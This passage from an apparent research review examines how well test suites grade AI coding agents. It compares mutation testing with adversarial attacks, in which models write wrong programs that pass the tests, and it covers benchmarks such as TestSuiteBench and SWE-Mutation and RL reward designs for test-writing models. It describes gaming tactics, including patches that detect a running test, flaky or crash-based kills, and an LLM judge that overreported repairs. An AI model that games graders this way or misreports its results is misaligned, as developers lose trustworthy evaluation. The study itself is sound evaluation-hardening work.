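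Even so, the result shows that a model's own wrong programs predict well which tests will accept its later wrong programs. But the method requires a stronger suite for comparison, and anyone who has one could use it as the grader. The method is most useful for choosing which tests to repair first. In this experiment, 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the falsely rewarded attempts.

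### Repairs that reject the reference patch

A test added to block a successful attack may also reject the correct fix. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write such tests for the hacked tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. Some of these imported code from the wrong place, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

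A language model judge didn't catch the problem reliably. It ruled that a test blocked its target patch in 92 cases, and Rajan could check 61 of these by running the code. The judge was right in 31 of those. In another 14, the test also failed on the reference patch, and in the remaining 16 it passed on both patches and so blocked nothing. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

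A test is useful here only if it passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong one, which can be checked by running it on both. A later version of the procedure included this check and produced valid tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually found in the SWE-agent-LM data, and for all 23 hackable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

Each of these tests blocks a known patch, but an attacker may find another. Attacking a repaired suite again tests whether it is harder to game. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that repeated rounds of attack and repair made later attacks succeed less often, while most legitimate solutions still passed.

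### Attacks and mutants compared

A test suite that kills most mutants can still accept wrong programs written to pass it. In the experiment by Kiele and colleagues, HumanEval's original tests killed 83% of the standard mutants that ran. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro could read those tests and had up to three attempts per task, it got a confirmed wrong program past them in 161 of 164 tasks.

A hackability rate of 98% barely distinguishes one task's tests from another's. To compare suites this weak, researchers would need a weaker attacker or a finer measure, such as the number of attempts an attacker needs.

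Mutation can also find gaps that attacks miss. Rajan showed this on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan damaged the reference solution's output instead of changing a program, by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting off part of the data, or replacing values with constants or missing entries. This produced 780 wrong outputs for 40 tasks without using a language model.

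The graders for 35 tasks rejected every output that was clearly wrong. Four graders accepted results that were off by more than the task's stated precision, and one accepted a table with missing values because it checked only each table's row count and minimum. The one-shot attacks had hacked none of these five tasks. A more persistent AI attacker, given up to an hour per task, finished its attempts on four of the five and failed each time.

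The attackers' failure makes sense because most of these gaps offer no shortcut. One grader accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. To exploit that, an agent would first have to produce a nearly correct map, which is most of the work. But an honest agent could make the same kind of error unknowingly by using a slightly wrong constant, and the grader would accept it. Such gaps therefore matter more for catching mistakes than for preventing gaming. They can also be hard to close. Rajan fixed four of the five graders but not the map grader, because only an expert in the field could say how large an error is acceptable.

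Attacks, in turn, reach programs that mutation operators would not produce, such as a patch that detects a running test or ignores the issue altogether, because these are not small changes to the reference solution. But an attack searches for only one way to pass the tests, and it gives no information beyond what the attacker thinks to try. Mutation applies each operator everywhere it can, so its results don't depend on anyone's ingenuity, and another researcher can reproduce them exactly.

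Yao and colleagues compared their audit with SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues' method of strengthening tests with mutants that a model writes in advance. On three benchmarks, the SWE-ABS tests rejected only 9.9% of the submissions that the audit had refuted. Tests that *TestJack* wrote in advance from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution did little better, rejecting 13.4%. The share rose to 72.4% only when *TestJack* examined some of the submissions. Having to guess the errors beforehand limited the tests more than the use of mutants did. The comparison also assumes that the audit's verdicts are correct, which is open to doubt. *TestJack* uses mutation testing too, to decide which parts of a submission to examine first.

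No study appears to have correlated mutation score with hackability rate across the same tasks. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' work on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5-mini found a passing variant somewhat more often in tasks where a standard mutant had survived. The correlation between these two yes-or-no outcomes is only 0.11, but it could not have exceeded 0.19 because standard mutants survived in so few tasks. The low value therefore doesn't settle whether the two measures are related. Li and colleagues also did not confirm that every variant was wrong.

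A natural next step would be to compute a mutation score for each of Rajan's 49 tasks, which already have results for several attackers. But 49 tasks are too few for a firm answer, because a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.4 or more. A study of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.12. Either study would also have to account for how easily the attacker can solve each task, since that explained most of the gap between hackable tasks and the rest on the public leaderboard.

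## Mutation scores as a grade and a reward for AI-written tests

So far the test suite has been the grader, but when a developer asks an agent to write tests, the suite itself needs grading. One way is to run it on a correct program, which it should accept, and on mutants, which it should reject. The mutation score is then the grade, and a developer can also use it as a training reward.

### Grading whole suites

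Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, give an agent the specification of a program and ask for a complete test suite. The agent never sees the program itself. They built the benchmark from 165 open-source command-line tools in three steps:

1. They took the tools and their test suites from an earlier benchmark, ProgramBench. A coding agent had written those suites from the projects' own tests and the programs' observed behaviour.
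2. GPT-5.6 Sol turned each suite into a specification, with a median length of about 5,600 words. Agents wrote trial programs and tests from it, and revised the specification wherever a failure came from vague or contradictory wording.
3. For each part of the specification, agents altered the reference program so that it broke one requirement and failed one chosen test. Egashira and colleagues dropped any mutant that the chosen test missed, or that more than 20% of the other tests also caught.

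This left a median of 67 mutants per tool. They are deliberately narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test.

To grade a suite, the benchmark first runs it three times on the reference program and discards every test that fails or gives inconsistent results. It then runs the remaining tests on the mutants. A suite containing only `assert False` scores zero because it has no tests left after the first step, which prevents it from killing every mutant and scoring 100%.

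The table gives results for six models. The last column is the share of reference tests passed by the agent's own program when the agent's task is to implement the specification instead of testing it.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Cost per suite | Own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
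| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

Misunderstanding the specification explains little of the shortfall. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score reached only 38.1%. Its suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites and often left out combinations of inputs. For example, one tool has a search command that accepts several files, and a mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and killed the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried only one.

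Weak assertions also lower the score. Another mutant prints a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant survived.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because its first and last columns use different scales. An average mutant fails only about two of several hundred reference tests, so it would score over 99% if it were graded as a program in the last column. Claude Opus 5's own programs fail about 8% of the reference tests, or 56 tests for a tool with the median of 679. The test suites it writes would probably reject most programs that faulty. A suite with a 55% chance of catching each of ten independent faults would miss all ten only 0.03% of the time.

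The low scores are more relevant to programs with a single narrow fault, such as a nearly correct patch or a careful cheat. They also don't measure how agents compare with human testers. A mutant enters the benchmark only if a reference test catches it, so the reference suites always score 100%.

The grading is generous in that, before computing the mutation score, the benchmark removes tests that reject the reference program. In a suite of 600 tests with a validity rate of 96%, that is about 24 tests. A developer who has only a specification has no reference program to find them with, so the suite would reject correct code.

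### Mutants selected because tests missed them

In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for real bugs. Their benchmark covers the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 300 more in nine other languages, with about three mutants per task. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote candidate mutants by altering the reference patch, and each mutant had to fail at least one of the original fail-to-pass tests. A model then wrote ten test suites per task. Sun and colleagues kept the half of the mutants that the suites missed most often, provided that more than three suites had missed each one.

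They report two main measures. The verified reproduction rate is the share of tasks where the agent's suite fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference patch. The detection rate is the share of mutants that the suites kill. The table gives both for the Python tasks, along with a second detection rate for mutants generated by fixed operators.

| Model | Verified reproduction | Fixed-operator mutants killed | Selected mutants killed |
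|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.2% | 73.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.6% | 73.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.2% | 72.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.4% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.0% | 55.6% | 25.6% |

All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones would presumably do better. Results also depend on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verified reproduction rate rose from 29.8% to 40.4% when the model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of a minimal agent that can only issue shell commands.

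DeepSeek-V3.1's suites killed 36% of the selected mutants, but only 10% of the suites distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code. Some of those kills may be worthless, because the formula for the detection rate doesn't exclude tests that also fail on the reference patch. The verified reproduction rate is less prone to this problem, but it uses only two programs per task, like SWE-bench's own filter.

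The average detection rate falls from 71.0% on the fixed-operator mutants to 39.8% on the selected ones. Sun and colleagues kept the selected mutants because model-written tests had missed them, so lower scores were almost guaranteed. They nonetheless take the drop as evidence that agent-written mutants are more realistic and harder to kill.

The selected mutants do separate the models better. Six of the seven models score within about three points of each other on the fixed-operator mutants but spread over 30 points on the selected ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-Coder wrote the mutants instead of Claude Sonnet 4, detection rates changed by less than 1.5 points and the ranking of the models barely changed.

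### Claude's tests and human tests

Comparing the wording of assertions could not settle whether agents write weaker tests than people. Mutation testing measures this more directly, and Leith found no sign that Claude's recent tests are weaker. The study compares Extractor, a private tool for analysing compiled Apple software, with two human-written projects, Django and the data library pandas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Extractor and its 1,423 tests over several weeks, mostly adding tests without a direct request.

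| Code that the mutants alter | Claude | Django | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that changed along with the test | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Code that the test executes | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Whole package, using the full suite | 58.8% | 58.3% | Not measured |

The first two rows show the kill rates of individual tests. The Django figure in the last row covers only its utilities package, which is about the same size as Extractor.

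Leith also calculated, with 95% confidence, that for code that a test executes, the kill rate of Claude's tests is at most 5.9 points below Django's and at most 2.0 points below pandas'. Tests that Claude had helped write killed 44.8% of the mutants in Quay and 58.8% in AWX, two other open-source projects.

The kill rates are hard to compare because each project has its own code and therefore its own mutants. If Extractor's mutants are easier to kill, an equal kill rate would mean its tests are weaker. The margins may also be too narrow, because the 695 mutants behind Claude's figure in the first row come from only 48 commits, and mutants of the same change tend to either all be killed or all survive.

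The result also covers only Python and recent Claude models. In Quay, AI agents reviewed the tests and people checked the worst cases. The review found critical flaws in 3.7% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.6 and later models, compared with 10.3% for earlier models.

A low kill rate was a useful warning that a test might be defective. Leith examined the 25 lowest-scoring Extractor tests under each of the first two measures, 42 tests in all, and found that five were defective. None of the 25 highest-scoring tests was. But one defective test killed 57% of its 37 mutants. The code had separate branches for lower-case and upper-case text, and the test checked only upper case. Of the 37 mutants, 35 altered the surrounding code and only one altered the lower-case branch. That mutant survived, which revealed the missing lower-case check even though the overall kill rate did not.

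### Surviving mutants as instructions

Several tools therefore give a language model the surviving mutants and ask it for tests that kill them. One is ACH, which Meta published in 2025. According to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), ACH uses one model first to write a few faults related to a particular concern, then to identify equivalent mutants, and finally to write tests that catch the faults. ACH also filters the tests by running them.

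*MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used surviving mutants to repair outdated Java tests. In one example, a code change altered the text a method returns, so an old assertion failed. An earlier tool, which aimed mainly for tests that run successfully, deleted the expected text, leaving nothing to compare the result with. The new tool replaced it with the correct text. With GPT-4.1, the new tool's tests reached a mutation score of 72%, higher than any earlier tool in the comparison. But the tool revises tests until they reach a set mutation score or it runs out of attempts, so it was optimising the same measure that Tian and colleagues used to evaluate it.

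Otterson tried to isolate how much this feedback contributes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a first test suite for a Python module, and the tool mutmut found the surviving mutants. A second model, the critic, then saw the survivors and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. A new test counted only if it passed twice on the unaltered module.

Separate runs are hard to compare because the first suite varies so much. On one module with 69 mutants, five first attempts by the same model killed between 29 and 45. A run with a critic could therefore beat a run without one because it started from a better suite.

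Otterson's second experiment removed this problem by saving each first suite and starting every comparison from the same copy. Otterson published the plan before running the experiment, which used five first suites for each of four modules. When Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the critic, it killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the first suite had missed (95% interval: 59% to 94%). The average ranged from 50% on one module to 99% on another.

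This is good evidence that the feedback caused the extra kills, but the critic had seen the mutants that determined its score. The experiment shows that a model can close gaps that are pointed out to it, not whether the new tests catch anything else.

Otterson's first experiment also produced a false result because the software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens, rejected the incomplete test files and recorded zero kills. A critic from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, therefore appeared to kill 217 mutants that Claude missed, while Claude appeared to kill none that GPT-5.6 Terra missed (*p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶).

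Otterson then raised the limit and made the software detect replies that were cut short. On one module, a gap of 32 mutants disappeared. Otterson could not get a valid rerun of another module, which accounted for 185 of the 217, and so excluded it. The remaining difference was five mutants to none, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.0625).

Two other faults would also have looked like a weak test suite in a results table. A crash in the mutation tool made every mutant appear to survive, and a configuration error stopped the software from running newly written tests. In training, the limit on replies would have penalised long answers whatever their quality.

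In the second experiment, the OpenAI critic killed about 18 percentage points more of the survivors than Claude did. But 39 of its 66 extra kills came from a single run in which the software rejected one of Claude's replies for bad formatting and cut off another, so the comparison partly measures how well each model works with this software.

### Rewarding newly killed mutants

Feedback improves one suite at a time, whereas training could make a model write better tests in general. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write tests one after another. The model is rewarded only for killing mutants that its earlier tests missed, because rewarding every kill would encourage it to write near-copies of a good test, which kill the same mutants again.

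Let *H* be the set of mutants that the earlier tests have killed and *M*(*t*) the set that test number *t* kills. The value of the new test is

Δ = sum of *w*ₘ over every mutant *m* that is in *M*(*t*) but not in *H*,

where the weight *w*ₘ is higher for mutants in more complex code. The reward for the test is then

- a large penalty, which also ends the attempt, if the test fails to run or fails on the correct program
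- −ρ, if it passes but kills nothing new
- α*Q* + βΔ, if it kills at least one new mutant.

The penalty ρ grows exponentially with the number of tests already written. *Q* scores the assertions, favouring exact comparisons and checks for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues capped *Q* so that the model couldn't collect reward just by adding more assertions.

The reward discourages tests that are useful only for catching faults that the chosen mutation operators don't produce. In the earlier shipping program, the three exact-value tests kill all six mutants. If the model then adds a test for a member who spends 10, it receives a penalty, because the two mutants this test kills are already dead. Yet this is the only one of the four tests that catches a program that ignores membership.

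The table compares the trained model with CodeRM-8B, the test-writing model it started from, and with the larger Qwen3-14B. The last column shows how often each model's tests picked a correct solution from ten candidates for a HumanEval exercise.

| Test writer | Mutants killed | Tests per suite | Correct pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 7.6 | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 5.1 | 44.5% |
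| Model trained on new kills | 74.0% | 6.1 | 48.8% |

Without the reward's rule that only new kills count, the share of mutants killed fell to 65.1%. Without the reward's penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew from 6.1 to 14.2 tests.

The gain in mutation score brought only a small improvement in choosing correct code. Training raised the share of mutants killed by 28.5 points, but the share of exercises where the tests picked a correct solution rose by 3 points, or five of HumanEval's 164 exercises. When the tests chose among 20 candidate solutions, the gain was two exercises. Tests from Qwen3-14B killed a share of mutants 13 points higher than tests from CodeRM-8B did, but picked slightly fewer correct solutions. At least one mutant in the evaluation came from the tool that supplied the training reward, so part of the higher score may reflect training on the same mutation operators.

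### Training on patches and tests together

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write both a patch and a test for it. They trained it on 230 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and evaluated it on the other 270.

For each attempt, fixed operators and a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced variants of the agent's patch. The training program ran the benchmark's own tests on these variants and on the agent's other attempts at the same task, then put those that failed in a set *S* of known wrong programs. It left out variants that passed, so the agent gained nothing by rejecting them.

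The total reward is

*R* = 3.0 × Correct + 1.0 × Verify + 0.4 × Edit + 0.2 × Process.

Correct is 1 if the patch passes the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. Edit and Process are small rewards for editing a sensible place and for reproducing the bug first. The part that grades the agent's test is

Verify = (members of *S* killed) / (size of *S*) + 0.5 if it kills all of them + *h*.

The last term, *h*, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. Verify can vary by at most 2 points, and Edit and Process together by at most 0.6. A correct patch is worth 3 points, so it always earns more than a wrong patch, however good the accompanying test is.

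Each assertion that kills a mutant receives a further bonus. Assertions that kill the same mutant share the credit, which makes repeated assertions less valuable.

The table shows how changes to the reward affected results on the 270 evaluation tasks. Precision is the share of patches accepted by the agent's test that the benchmark counts as correct.

| Training | Tasks solved | Precision |
|---|---|---|
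| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward, fixed-operator mutants only | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| Full reward, crashes also count as kills | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding correct patches made the agent better at repair but hardly improved its tests. Adding mutants from fixed operators improved the tests considerably, and adding model-written mutants improved them by about as much again. Even mutants from a weaker model raised precision from 35.0% to 37.5%. The typical test had no assertions before this training and 11 afterwards.

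At a precision of 41.7%, most of the patches that the trained tests accept are still wrong. The tests accept 80% of correct patches and 12.6% of wrong ones, so the earlier selection formula would give this precision if about a tenth of the candidates were correct. The labels also contain errors, because they come from SWE-bench Verified's flawed tests.

### When the score becomes the target

When a model is rewarded for killing mutants, any kill that doesn't depend on checking the program's behaviour is a shortcut. For example, even a test without assertions can kill a mutant that crashes. Mohsin and colleagues give credit only when an assertion fails. As the table shows, counting crashes as kills lowered precision by almost nine points.

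Unreliable tests are another shortcut to a high score. A test that fails at random a third of the time has a 44% chance of passing Otterson's two runs on the correct program, and a 30% chance of passing the three runs in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark. Ten such tests would kill 98% of mutants, whatever the mutants do. More runs on the correct program would help, as would rerunning each test that appears to kill a mutant.

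Over-strict tests can also raise the score, as the shipping example with the exact error message showed, and they pass on the reference program. Mohsin and colleagues tried subtracting credit from assertions that reject correct alternative patches. The share of correct alternatives accepted rose from 78% to 84%, and the agent solved slightly more tasks. It also rejected more wrong patches from other systems.

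If the starting program has a bug, mutation testing has to leave out any test that exposes it. Otterson's software automatically discards every test that fails on the existing module, which removed 19 tests in the first experiment. Repairing an outdated assertion can also hide a bug if the change that broke the assertion was a mistake.

Egashira and colleagues withhold the program from the agent, which prevents it from copying the program's results. However, they derived the specifications from the program's observed behaviour, so a bug in the program may have become a requirement. Mohsin and colleagues use the benchmark's tests to identify wrong patches, and these tests are independent of the agent's own code. This is possible only where good tests already exist.

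Tests can also become fitted to one source of mutants. Mohsin and colleagues measured how often the trained agent's tests rejected wrong programs from sources increasingly unlike the training data:

| Source of wrong programs | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 91% |
| Operators left out of training | 84% |
| A model left out of training | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by other systems | 74% |

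Most of the decline probably reflects how much harder the real failed repairs were to catch, rather than overfitting. Reinforcement learning raised the share of programs that the agent's tests rejected by 11 to 12 points for every one of these sources, so the benefit carried over almost in full to the real failed repairs. This is the best evidence so far that a mutation reward can improve tests against errors outside the mutant set. However, those failed repairs were honest attempts, not programs written to pass the agent's tests.

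Mutants can be fitted to tests as well. When Egashira and colleagues let an agent write mutants without guidance, it sometimes copied values from the test that was supposed to catch them. One mutant misbehaved only when a user entered three particular domain names, so a suite could test the feature thoroughly with other names and still miss it. The researchers told the agent to change the program's logic instead, and removed the remaining cases during an audit.

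Fresh mutants are the most general safeguard, and a simple bound shows how many are needed. Suppose a suite kills all of *M* mutants drawn independently from some source. With 95% confidence, the share of further mutants from that source that would survive is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*M*).

The bound is 31% for eight mutants, the number in a worked example by Mohsin and colleagues, and 4.4% for 67, the median in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark. It holds only if the tests were fixed before anyone drew the mutants, so it doesn't apply if a model has revised its tests until they killed every one of those mutants.
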